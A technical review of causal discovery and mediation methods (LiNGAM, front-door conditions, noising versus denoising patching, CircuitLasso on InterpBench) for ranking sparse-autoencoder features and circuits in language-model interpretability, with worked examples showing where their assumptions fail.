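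The background may include only things that the treatment does not affect. *High-dimensional Multivariate Mediation with Application to Neuroimaging Data* (Chén, Crainiceanu and colleagues, 2015) therefore lists a separate condition that the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

Randomly choosing which version of each prompt the model gets ensures that the part of the assumption about the treatment holds, but not the part about the mediator. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020), in *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown*, point out that data cannot test the part about the mediator. They recommend adjusting for measurements of the mediators and outcome taken before the treatment, even in a randomized trial.

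The assumption about the mediator is especially doubtful in a network. A feature's value is a fixed function of the prompt, so among prompts with the same T, it varies only because the prompts differ in other ways, such as subject or length. Those differences can also affect the output through other features, and the coefficient b then includes that influence even if the researcher randomized T.

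### A copy that looks like a mediator

A small example shows how large the error can be. Let a coin flip set T to 0 or 1, and suppose that

M₁ = T + u
M₂ = M₁ + w
Y = 2M₁

where u and w are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.25. M₁ carries the whole effect of T on the output. M₂ is a noisy copy of M₁ that nothing else uses, so changing it leaves Y exactly where it was.

We can now analyse M₂ on its own. Switching T from 0 to 1 raises M₂ by 1 on average, so a = 1. Among prompts with the same T, M₂ has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 2 with Y, so b = 2/1.25 = 1.6. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 1.6, compared with 2.0 for M₁. The regression attributes the remaining 0.4 of the total effect to a direct path from T to Y that does not exist. Using more prompts would reduce the noise in these estimates but not the bias.

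The problem is that M₁ is a common cause of M₂ and Y. Adding M₁ to the regression solves it, since Y then depends on M₁ with a coefficient of 2 and on M₂ with a coefficient of 0. But this works only if the researcher has recorded M₁, and recorded it accurately:

| Analysis | Indirect effect of M₁ | Indirect effect of M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (the true effects) | 2 | 0 |
| Each feature alone | 2.0 | 1.6 |
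| Both in one regression | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both, with M₁ recorded with an error variance of 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Both, with M₁ recorded with an error variance of 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| M₁ not recorded | – | 1.6 |

With the larger recording error, the copy ranks above the real mediator. This could easily happen with SAE features, which only partially reconstruct the activations, so they may be imprecise measurements of whatever the network uses.

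If M₁ is also in the pool, it still ranks first, so the mistaken 1.6 leads to only one wasted test. The mistake matters more when a mediator has many copies, because they can fill the top of the list and push down features with smaller but real effects.

A joint regression can also hide features that matter. If the last equation is changed to Y = 2M₂, M₁ acts on the output through M₂. Patching M₁ changes M₂, which changes Y, and both features have a true indirect effect of 2. But the joint regression gives M₁ a coefficient of zero, as the regression in the LiNGAM tutorial's model did for F₁. Analysing each feature alone gives the right answer here but the wrong one in the original example, where the joint regression is right. A researcher can't determine which situation applies from the data on T and a single feature.

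In principle, the order of the layers solves this problem. If M₁ lies in an earlier layer than M₂, the researcher can include M₁ in the regression for M₂ but leave M₂ out of the regression for M₁. This gives the right indirect effects in both versions of the example. In general, each feature needs adjustment for features in its own and earlier layers, but not for those in later layers. The method works only if the recorded features include every earlier common cause.

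### Methods for thousands of mediators

A joint regression on a whole SAE dictionary is difficult because there are many variables with strong correlations between them. The same problem arises in neuroscience and genetics, and statisticians have developed mediation methods for it.

Chén and colleagues used brain scans of 33 people who received painful heat on the forearm and rated the pain. The scans measured activity at hundreds of thousands of points, and the researchers wanted to find which activity carried the effect of temperature on the rating. Some earlier studies had analysed each point separately, which has the same weakness as analysing M₂ alone. But a single regression on all the points has no unique solution, because there are far more points than people.

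Chén and colleagues instead look for weighted combinations of the points, which they call directions of mediation. For any weights w, they treat the weighted sum of the activity as a single mediator and fit the two usual regressions. The first direction is the w of length 1 for which the two regressions together fit best. Each further direction is the best one at right angles to the earlier ones, which lets them estimate its coefficients separately. For a language model, this method would give a few directions in activation space that a researcher could try steering along, but it would not rank dictionary features. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so the researcher would have to steer both ways.

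The method favors combinations that vary with the treatment and predict the outcome, and a good copy of a mediator does both. Chén and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They take no position on whether the effects they estimate are causal, and suggest treating them as exploratory when the assumptions fail.

Loh and colleagues redefine the indirect effect by giving a mediator a random draw from its distribution under the other treatment, rather than the value it would have had for the same person under that treatment. They estimate the effect by fitting one model of the outcome on all the mediators and simulating the draws. They applied the method to find which genes carry the effect of a small RNA molecule on the three-month survival of brain cancer patients. The method allows the mediators to affect each other in an unknown order and to share hidden causes, both of which are likely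 among a network's features.

The method has two limits for ranking, however. It still assumes that the mediators and the outcome share no unmeasured cause, and it counts only those paths from a mediator to the outcome that don't pass through another mediator. In the example with Y = 2M₂, M₁ would score zero, although steering it moves the output. Ranking features this way would find the last recorded step before the output but could miss earlier steps.

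### Front-door conditions for steering

*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a different justification, based on Pearl's front-door criterion. The criterion can identify the effect of X on Y from passive data even when X and Y have a hidden common cause. It requires a measured mediator that carries the entire effect and shares no hidden cause with X or Y. In the textbook example, X is smoking, Y is lung cancer, and the mediator is tar in the lungs.

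Doan and colleagues let X be the prompt, H the activations at one layer, and Y the output. They set three conditions. H must carry all influence from X to Y. No back-door path (a path that starts with an arrow into H) may connect H to Y once X is taken into account. Every relevant value of H must have a positive probability given X. This last condition, positivity, is needed because observed data contain no evidence about the effect of a value that never occurs.

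A complete layer meets the condition of carrying all the influence, because in a standard transformer everything that later layers compute from the prompt passes through that layer's activations at all token positions. But positivity fails, because a given prompt x always produces the same value h, so the steered value h + δ never occurs with that prompt. Doan and colleagues argue that positivity holds because the early layers map prompts smoothly into a continuous space, but each prompt still has only one value under that mapping.

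Their formula runs into the same obstacle:

P(Y | do(H = h + δ)) = Σ P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x) × P(H = h′ | X = x)

The first factor does not contain h′, and the second sums to 1 over h′, so the expression reduces to the output distribution for prompt x with activations h + δ. Passive data on x cannot provide this distribution. Doan and colleagues estimate it by adding δ to the activations and running the remaining layers, which is ordinary steering.

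A ranking needs effects for individual features or small groups, so the conditions would have to hold for a subset S of the layer. Doan and colleagues say they hold provided S captures every dimension that mediates the behaviour Y. Let R be the rest of the layer. The prompt X determines both S and R, and R also feeds into the later layers. If R affects the behaviour at all, the path X → R → Y bypasses S, so S doesn't carry all of the prompt's influence. R also creates confounding, because the path S ← X → R → Y connects S to Y through the prompt. Adjusting for X would block this path but leave no variation in S to learn from.

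The conditions can therefore hold for a subset only if everything outside it is irrelevant to the behaviour. A researcher who already knew this would have little need for a ranking, and the direct way to test it is to intervene on R.

Experiments by Doan and colleagues suggest that a subset of dimensions can be enough for steering. They trained a steering vector together with a mask that sets most of its entries to zero. They report that the masked vectors mostly worked nearly as well as full ones on four tasks with two 7-billion-parameter models. For power-seeking answers, the masked vector's average score at the strongest setting was about 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.94 for the full vector. But the dimensions outside the mask may still carry the behaviour when the model isn't being steered.

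Doan and colleagues also reported that the 26.7% of dimensions in one mask accounted for 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. This is weak evidence of mediation because each layer adds its output to its input and passes on the sum, so a vector added to certain dimensions will show up in the same dimensions at the next layer anyway. The average changes they report for the masked dimensions and for all dimensions also imply a share closer to 58%.

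### Why patching can give two different rankings

So far, patching has served as the ground truth for checking observational scores. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching itself can give two very different rankings of the same components.

Call the prompt with T = 1 clean and the one with T = 0 corrupted. An experimenter can patch in either direction:

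denoising effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
noising effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value. Noising runs the clean prompt and corrupts one component. Their effects are the two indirect effects defined at the start of this section. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" and the noising effect the "natural indirect effect", whereas Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the denoising formula.

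The difference between the denoising and noising effects is an interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Suppose that a component M and everything that bypasses it, B, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If Y is the larger of M and B, either one is enough to make Y equal 1. Denoising M then has an effect of 1, and noising M has an effect of 0 because B keeps Y at 1. If Y = M × B, both are necessary, so denoising M has an effect of 0 and noising M has an effect of 1. M matters in both cases, but denoising detects it only in the first and noising only in the second.

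Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for the 144 attention heads of the small GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The corrupted prompts used other names and had no repetition. The output was the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. An earlier study had worked out the roles of 26 heads by hand, partly by ablating them in groups. Four of these heads show how far apart the two rankings are:

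| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| L8H6 | keeps attention off the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repetition | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |

Denoising finds the heads that write the answer but largely misses those that detect the repetition, because restoring one of these has no effect while the heads that depend on it still have corrupted inputs. Noising finds the heads that detect the repetition but underestimates the importance of those that write the answer, because other heads compensate for their loss.

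How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest, and how strongly the later layers curve. It is therefore zero if the later layers respond linearly. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation between noising and denoising in the small GPT-2 was 0.996. For the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 with the new names. It was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for the medium GPT-2 on the name task and 0.10 for the largest GPT-2 on a task about comparing years.

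This limits how well any observational score can do. When the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.15, no ranking can correlate above about 0.76 with both. A score that reproduced the denoising order perfectly would look almost useless when tested by noising. A fair evaluation therefore requires stating which patch was used and how the prompts differed, and ideally reporting results for both directions.

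The standard product of coefficients cannot reproduce the disagreement because it assumes that treatment and mediator do not interact. A researcher can drop this assumption by adding a term dTM to the regression for Y. The estimated indirect effect is then ab for denoising and a(b + d) for noising, so the same passive data yield two rankings. The extra term doesn't remove any confounding, and M₂ would still wrongly score as a mediator under both in the original example.

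Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied attention heads and the fully connected blocks between them, so the size of the effect for SAE features remains unknown. Their argument still applies to these features, since information can bypass a single feature as easily as a single head. The denoising effect also varied widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the average effect for 22 of the 26 heads.

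Components also interact, so it is risky to pick a group from a list of individual scores. On the task about years, ablating one fully connected block lowered the model's performance by 0.37 and ablating another lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11. On the name task, ablating the 26 known heads lowered performance by 4.75 points, while ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model as long as the 26 are working, but push it towards the wrong name when the 26 are ablated.

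## Where neural networks break the assumptions

LiNGAM assumes linear equations, independent non-Gaussian errors, no cycles and no hidden common causes. Observational mediation analysis assumes that a mediator shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome. A single run of a neural network has no cycles, but the other assumptions fail to varying degrees. Researchers can repair some of these failures because they can inspect the whole network.

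### The errors come from the prompt

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a language model as a causal model in which the input text is the only external variable and determines every activation and output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes networks the same way. For a given input and intervention, nothing inside the network is random, so randomness enters only through the choice of inputs and interventions.

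LiNGAM assumes that each variable has its own independent source of variation. In a network, the prompt is the only source, and the "error" in a feature's equation is whatever the recorded causes don't explain. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, fit sparse linear regressions to recorded activations and interpret the residuals as linearization error, the gap between the network's real computation and the best linear approximation to it on the observed prompts.

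Two such errors can still be independent if they depend on unrelated properties of the prompt, but whether those properties are unrelated depends on the dataset. Suppose one error depends on a prompt's length and the other on whether it contains a date. The errors are independent in a dataset where length is unrelated to whether a prompt contains a date, but dependent in one where prompts with dates tend to be longer. A test for independent errors can therefore pass on one dataset and fail on another without any change in the network.

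Recording more variables does not solve this. If a researcher records everything a feature depends on, the feature is a function F(x) of the recorded variables x, and so is the error left after subtracting the best linear fit. LiNGAM requires this error to be independent of x, but a function of x can be independent of x only if it is constant. A constant has zero variance, which Shimizu and colleagues do not allow for an error. LiNGAM's assumptions can therefore hold exactly only if the data omit some of the feature's causes and the omitted part is independent of the recorded part.

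The PC algorithm also makes errors when one variable is an exact function of another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which X fully determines Y. Y adds no information about Z once X is known, so PC removes the edge between Y and Z. It also removes the edge between X and Z, because X adds no information about Z once Y is known. Z ends up unconnected, although both X and Y affect it.

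### Nonlinear layers

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds two vectors to the one it receives:

zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here z is the running total, known as the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads, and m is the output of the fully connected block. The additions are linear, but the computations that produce a and m are not. Attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on activations. Normalization divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, so strengthening one feature slightly weakens all the others. Activation functions are flat in some ranges and steep in others.

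LiNGAM's independence condition can fail for ReLU, a common activation function. Let x₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let x₂ = max(0, x₁). Regressing x₂ on x₁ gives a slope of 0.5 and leaves the residual |x₁|/2 − 1/4. This residual is uncorrelated with x₁ but completely determined by it, so the true direction fails the condition. Hyvärinen and Smith's measure selects the wrong direction, because the non-Gaussianity of predictor and residual adds up to about 0.11 for x₁ → x₂ and 0.30 for x₂ → x₁. The measure tends to select non-Gaussian variables as causes, and x₂ is very non-Gaussian because it is exactly zero half the time.

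Yin and colleagues defend linear regression as an approximation, arguing that a real dependence will generally produce a nonzero coefficient even when the relation is curved. They also report that a nonlinear version of their method found essentially the same graph but required much more computation. However, if x₂ = |x₁| in the example above, the coefficient is exactly zero even though x₂ depends on x₁.

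A linear equation also gives a feature the same effect in all circumstances, whereas a network may respond to an intervention in ways that never appear on ordinary prompts. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution to the output of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, then ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also removes input to later layers. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer increased its contribution after they ablated an earlier one. Recordings of normal runs may contain no trace of this compensation.

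The same experiments give some support to methods that look for sparse graphs. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, most later attention layers hardly changed their contribution, apart from the one that compensated. But this evidence concerns whole layers, not SAE features.

### Features that are usually zero

An SAE computes each feature's strength by applying a set of weights to the activation vector, adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it falls below a threshold. Most features are therefore zero on most tokens. This makes them strongly non-Gaussian, as LiNGAM requires. But Shimizu and colleagues also require continuous errors, and a variable that is usually exactly zero rarely fits an equation with a continuous error.

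Suppose that f₂ = 0.8f₁ + e₂. On every token where f₁ is active and f₂ is exactly zero, e₂ must equal −0.8f₁, so the error e₂ cannot be independent of the cause f₁. The same problem arises for any pair of features in which the first is sometimes active without the second.

Some SAEs, such as those in *Qwen-Scope*, add another dependence between features by keeping a fixed number active on each token. When one feature becomes active, another has to drop out. Two features can therefore be negatively correlated because of this limit and not because of the language model.

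Rare activity also shrinks the useful sample. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, the average feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Two unrelated features that are each active this rarely would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens. Related features are active together much more often, but even a large collection of text may contain few tokens useful for estimating how two particular features vary together.

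Yin and colleagues average each feature over all the tokens in a sentence before fitting their regressions. The averages contain fewer zeros, but they don't show which tokens a feature was active on. This loses useful information, because token order rules out many causal arrows.

### Hidden common causes

According to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), violations of causal sufficiency are inevitable in the real world because researchers can't always observe every variable. They can observe every variable in a neural network, but ranking only a selection of its features reintroduces the violation.

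Even a researcher who records every feature in a dictionary will miss some common causes. One is the SAE's reconstruction error, which depends on the same prompt as the features and also reaches later layers. Yin and colleagues give it as one reason causal sufficiency holds only approximately in a transformer. Another missed common cause is the residual stream, which carries forward the contributions of all earlier layers, including those the researcher left out.

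Feature splitting can also hide a common cause. A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature, such as legal language, with several narrow ones, such as contracts and court rulings. If the network computes with the broad property, that property drives all the narrow features but is missing from the data. The missing properties may also vary between training runs. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, warns that two SAEs trained on the same activations can produce substantially different dictionaries, and recommends checking that features recur across runs before looking for causal relations between them.

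The residual stream also produces near-copies of features. A direction that one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer changes it, so SAEs trained on neighbouring layers can have features that respond to almost the same thing. A researcher who records only the later copy can mistake it for a cause, as with M₂ in the mediation example.

Recording both copies creates a statistical problem instead. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), near-deterministic relations are to be expected wherever variables are almost indistinguishable, as with neighbouring points on a climate map, and can break the assumptions of standard discovery algorithms. In a regression on two features with a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each coefficient is about 50 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, so getting the same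 precision would take about 50 times as many prompts.

### What the architecture provides

A researcher who knows the network's design can rule out many arrows before looking at any data:

| From | To | Possible effect within one forward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | Later layer, same token | Yes |
| Earlier layer | Later layer, later token | Yes, through attention |
| Later layer | Earlier layer | No |
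| Any activation | Any activation at an earlier token | No |
| Attention output | Output of the fully connected block in the same layer, same token | Yes, in most designs |
| Feature | Another feature read from the same activations | No |

The causal order between layers is already known, so LiNGAM's test of direction is not needed there. Yin and colleagues use regressions for the remaining task of deciding which arrows exist and how strong they are.

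Layer order applies only within one forward pass. When a model writes text, each new token joins the input to the next pass. A feature in a late layer can therefore influence a feature in an early layer at the next token by affecting which token the model picks. A study that averages features over a whole generated answer can't rely on layer order alone.

Recording all of a layer's activations at every token position restores causal sufficiency. Later layers compute everything from these activations, so a complete recording leaves no hidden common cause of the next layer's features. Recording every SAE feature and the reconstruction error works equally well, since the two add up to the original activations.

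A complete recording of Qwen3-8B has 81,920 numbers per layer for a 20-token prompt. An ordinary regression on one layer needs more than 81,920 prompts, and even a sparse regression has to separate many strongly correlated variables. A complete recording also leaves no independent error, so it supports a regression on the previous layer but not LiNGAM's test of direction. A subset of features is easier to analyze, but anything left out can again be a common cause.

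### Features from the same layer

*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) describes each neuron in a feedforward network as a function of the neurons in the previous layer. Neurons in the same layer do not take each other as inputs. Neither do SAE features, since each is computed from the same activation vector using its own weights. Two features read from the same layer in one forward pass therefore cannot cause one another.

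LiNGAM can find an arrow between them all the same. Let s and t be two independent, non-Gaussian properties of the prompt, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. For instance, s might measure how formal the prompt is and t how much it concerns law. Suppose that two features in the same layer respond to them as follows:

f₁ = s
f₂ = 0.8s + t

Since f₁ equals s, we can write the second equation as f₂ = 0.8f₁ + t. This satisfies every assumption of LiNGAM. The relation is linear, the errors s and t are independent and non-Gaussian, there are no cycles, and there is no hidden common cause because f₁ records s exactly. When DirectLiNGAM regresses f₂ on f₁, the residual is t, which is independent of f₁. When it regresses f₁ on f₂, the residual and the predictor both contain s and t, so they are dependent. The algorithm therefore concludes that f₁ causes f₂ with a coefficient of 0.8.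 The package's check for independent errors has no violation to detect, and more prompts would only make the result look more certain.

But ablating f₁ leaves f₂ unchanged, because the network computed f₂ from the previous layer. In a different network, f₂ might lie in a later layer and be computed as 0.8f₁ + t, so ablating f₁ would change it. The recorded data would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of the recordings can tell the two networks apart. The arrow correctly describes how formality and legal content vary across the prompts, but not how the network computes f₂.

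The mistake carries over to a ranking. Let the output be Y = 2f₂ + v, where v is another independent, non-Gaussian property of the prompt with a variance of 1. The two features then get these scores:

| Score | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on Y of raising the feature by one unit | 0 | 2 |
| Total effect according to LiNGAM | 1.6 | 2 |
| Coefficient when regressing Y on both features | 0 | 2 |
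| Coefficient when regressing Y on that feature alone | 1.6 | 2 |
| Correlation with Y | 0.58 | 0.93 |

LiNGAM wrongly attributes to f₁ an effect through f₂, while the regression on both features is correct. In the tutorial's model, LiNGAM was correct and the regression was wrong, because F₁ did act through other variables. Deciding which analysis to trust requires knowing where the features come from, which the architecture shows. A researcher can forbid arrows within a layer and regress later features or the output on all the recorded features of that layer together.

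This works only if f₂ is among them. Yin and colleagues argue that the penalty in a sparse regression filters out weak dependencies, including those that omitted variables create. But if f₂ is missing, f₁ gets a coefficient of 1.6, which would be too large for a moderate penalty to filter out.

Ablating f₁ can also appear to affect f₂ within the same layer. The ablation removes f₁'s direction from the activation vector. Rerunning the SAE on the edited vector may then change f₂, because f₂'s weights overlap with that direction. The size of this change depends on the geometry of the dictionary, not on the 0.8 that LiNGAM estimated.

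Song discusses a method that fits causal arrows between features at the same token, and from earlier tokens to later ones. One same-token relation is between features for months and features for full dates. Song reasonably interprets same-token relations as co-occurrence, mutual constraint or local composition. Two features from the same layer cannot affect each other within a forward pass, even when they belong to different tokens. Song recommends testing by intervention as the last step, after the search for structure.

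### What each kind of evidence can support

The gap between describing prompts and describing a network is one case of a more general problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence can support. They sort evidence by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observing, intervening and reasoning about what would have happened in a particular case. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

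| Evidence | Question | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
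| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

On this view, evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. LiNGAM uses added assumptions to get from the first rung to the second, so its conclusions about interventions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Joshi and colleagues also ask whether the evidence identifies the quantity in question. If a layer's activations predict refusal, another concept in an earlier layer may affect both, and the predictions alone cannot rule this out.

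Intervening on activations instead of only observing them does not remove every ambiguity. If patching a group of components produces a behaviour, the group is sufficient for it, but other groups may be sufficient too. A steering direction that reliably produces refusals may mix several concepts, and it may not be a variable that the model normally uses.

Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to check how common such overstatements are. Roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. The result depends on how the study assigned words such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder. They attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

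Because the network is deterministic, an experimenter can test a counterfactual claim about its activations by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed and seeing how the output changes. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, an experimenter first has to establish which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

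### Does a ranking need a true model?

One reply to these objections is that a ranking makes no causal claim. A score has to correlate with the features' real effects to show which to test first, but the model behind it doesn't have to be true. Yin and colleagues take this position on their regression weights, which they use to rank dependencies rather than measure them. Guo and colleagues take a similar view of observational scores in general, although they prove that such scores do not identify an intervention's effect.

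The example with f₁ and f₂ partly supports this reply. LiNGAM wrongly assigns f₁ an effect, but it still ranks f₂ first, as does correlation. The false arrow leads to one unnecessary test. But the correct ranking is partly luck. If f₂ were 1.5s + t, LiNGAM would assign f₁ a total effect of 3 per unit and rank it above f₂. Measuring effects per standard deviation would restore the right order in this case.

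Joshi and colleagues attribute a broader version of the reply to Neel Nanda and others. On this pragmatic view, researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen test tasks, whether or not it recovers the model's true structure. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is weak evidence of success in other situations, unless the evidence rules out explanations that fit the test results but fail elsewhere. They point to classifiers that were trained on SAE features and stopped working when the data changed.

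The objection matters less for a ranking than for a finished explanation, because researchers still test every feature near the top by intervening on it. But it does apply when deciding whether to trust the ranking on a new set of prompts. In the example, the correlations with the output are 0.58 for f₁ and 0.93 for f₂. If the researcher switches to prompts that vary less in legal content, so that the standard deviation of t falls from 1 to 0.2, the correlations become 0.83 and 0.86. With a modest number of prompts, f₁ could easily rank first. The network and the true effects (0 and 2) haven't changed, but the score is now nearly useless for telling these two features apart.

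## Controlled tests with a known answer

A network can break LiNGAM's assumptions and still yield a useful ranking, so only tests can show how well these methods work. The most direct test uses a network with a known circuit, which is a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. A researcher can compare a method's output with that circuit and count the edges the method found, missed and wrongly added.

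Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real language model. Circuits that people have worked out by hand are a poor substitute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which many published circuits failed strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) examined the best-known example, the circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the name that appears only once, and found that some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. If a discovery method's result differs from such a circuit, the error may be in the circuit.

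### Building a network around a circuit

Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the circuits first and then training small transformers to contain them. They started with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. A compiled network has a known circuit, but most of its weights and activations are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained network. They therefore trained a second transformer to carry out the same computation with more ordinary weights. During training, they repeatedly applied activation patching and penalised three kinds of mistake:

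- a wrong answer on an ordinary input
- after a patch inside the circuit, an output that differs from the compiled network's output after the same patch
- after a patch outside the circuit, any change in the output.

The third penalty was new. Without it, components outside the circuit also affected the output.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models, and most tests use 16 of them. In those 16, patching a component outside the circuit usually changed none of the outputs, and never more than 9% of them. Setting these components to their average values gave similar results, but setting them to zero did not. In one model, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. The answer key is therefore reliable for methods that patch components or set them to their averages, but not for methods that zero them.

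Another model contains a simplified circuit for the name task. It has six layers, four attention heads per layer and activation vectors of 64 numbers, which makes it far smaller than even GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues caution that each model runs only one algorithm and results on such small networks may not apply to large ones. They left out SAEs because the models have too few features for a meaningful test.

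### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, their method for finding circuits by sparse regression. It predicts the activations of each component from those of all earlier components by minimising

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where X holds the recorded activations, with one column per prompt. The entry aᵢⱼ of A is the weight of activation i in the prediction of activation j, and ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This penalty, called the l1 penalty or lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. The remaining weights give the edges of the estimated circuit.

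Yin and colleagues set the direction of each edge by fixing the weight from activation i to activation j at zero unless i comes before j in the network's order of computation.

CircuitLasso uses the same inputs as the rival methods, which are ordinary prompts and corrupted versions of them. It pools the two sets and averages each activation over the tokens of a prompt. It needs one forward pass per prompt and doesn't compute gradients or change the activations.

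The comparison methods were two forms of gradient attribution for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a single gradient, while EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages several, as Marks and colleagues did. Accuracy was measured by the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges to add, remove or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. The table gives averages over all 17 tasks and over the 16 without the name task. Its last row gives the score for returning no edges.

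| Method | Distance, 17 tasks | Distance, 16 tasks | Share of true edges found, 16 tasks | False edges per circuit, 16 tasks | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 40% | 0.44 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | 2.06 | – | – | about 60 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49% | 0.54 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 30% | 0.85 | 33.7 |
| No edges | – | 3.31 | 0% | 0 | – |

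CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and took a third of the time. The two methods had identical results on 11 of the 16 tasks, and CircuitLasso's average distance was never lower than EAP-IG's on the other five. Yin and colleagues describe the methods as comparable but don't claim that they are statistically equivalent.

These results look less impressive beside the last row of the table. The 16 circuits have only 3.3 edges on average, and nine of them have two. CircuitLasso makes 29% fewer errors than an empty graph, EAP-IG 34% fewer and EAP only 7% fewer. On four of the 16 tasks, CircuitLasso found none of the true edges. The totals also imply that plain EAP, the weakest method on the small circuits, did best on the name task, with about 12 errors compared with about 16 each for CircuitLasso and EAP-IG, though this is a single case.

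EAP may also be an unusually weak baseline on this benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that EAP performed poorly because the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect accuracy. In their comparison, ACDC, a method that tests edges by intervening on them, outperformed EAP and was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Yin and colleagues did not include ACDC. They call EAP and EAP-IG "intervention-based", but both methods use gradients to estimate the effects of interventions.

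### Missed edges and easy cases

Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the 16 tasks, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. Yin and colleagues consider missed edges preferable to false ones, which they say generally cause more trouble in practice. That may be true of a finished circuit diagram, but missed edges are worse when choosing what to test first, because testing exposes only false edges.

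The structural Hamming distance also measures the graph's accuracy at only one cut-off, whereas a researcher with a ranked list can keep testing further down. A better measure for ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Tan and colleagues tested two of their own methods on 16 circuits from an extended version of InterpBench, and each had a median AUROC of about 0.95. Neither method is purely observational. One is a neural network that was trained on other models' known circuits and takes gradients as some of its inputs. The other learns which edges matter by repeatedly masking them while the transformer runs. We don't have an AUROC for CircuitLasso, so we can't tell how well its weights rank the edges.

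InterpBench may also be too easy for observational methods. According to Gupta and colleagues, the third penalty makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A regression can't give weight to a component that never varies. In a real network, the main danger is a component that varies with the output without affecting it, such as the copy M₂ in the mediation example. If training has removed most of these components, CircuitLasso's low rate of false edges shows little about how it would handle them.

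### The missing test of LiNGAM

CircuitLasso does not need to infer direction and does not use non-Gaussian errors. Yin and colleagues point out that Reisach and colleagues' criticism of NOTEARS therefore does not apply to it, since it cannot infer the causal order from the variances. Good results for CircuitLasso are therefore also not evidence for LiNGAM's way of finding direction.

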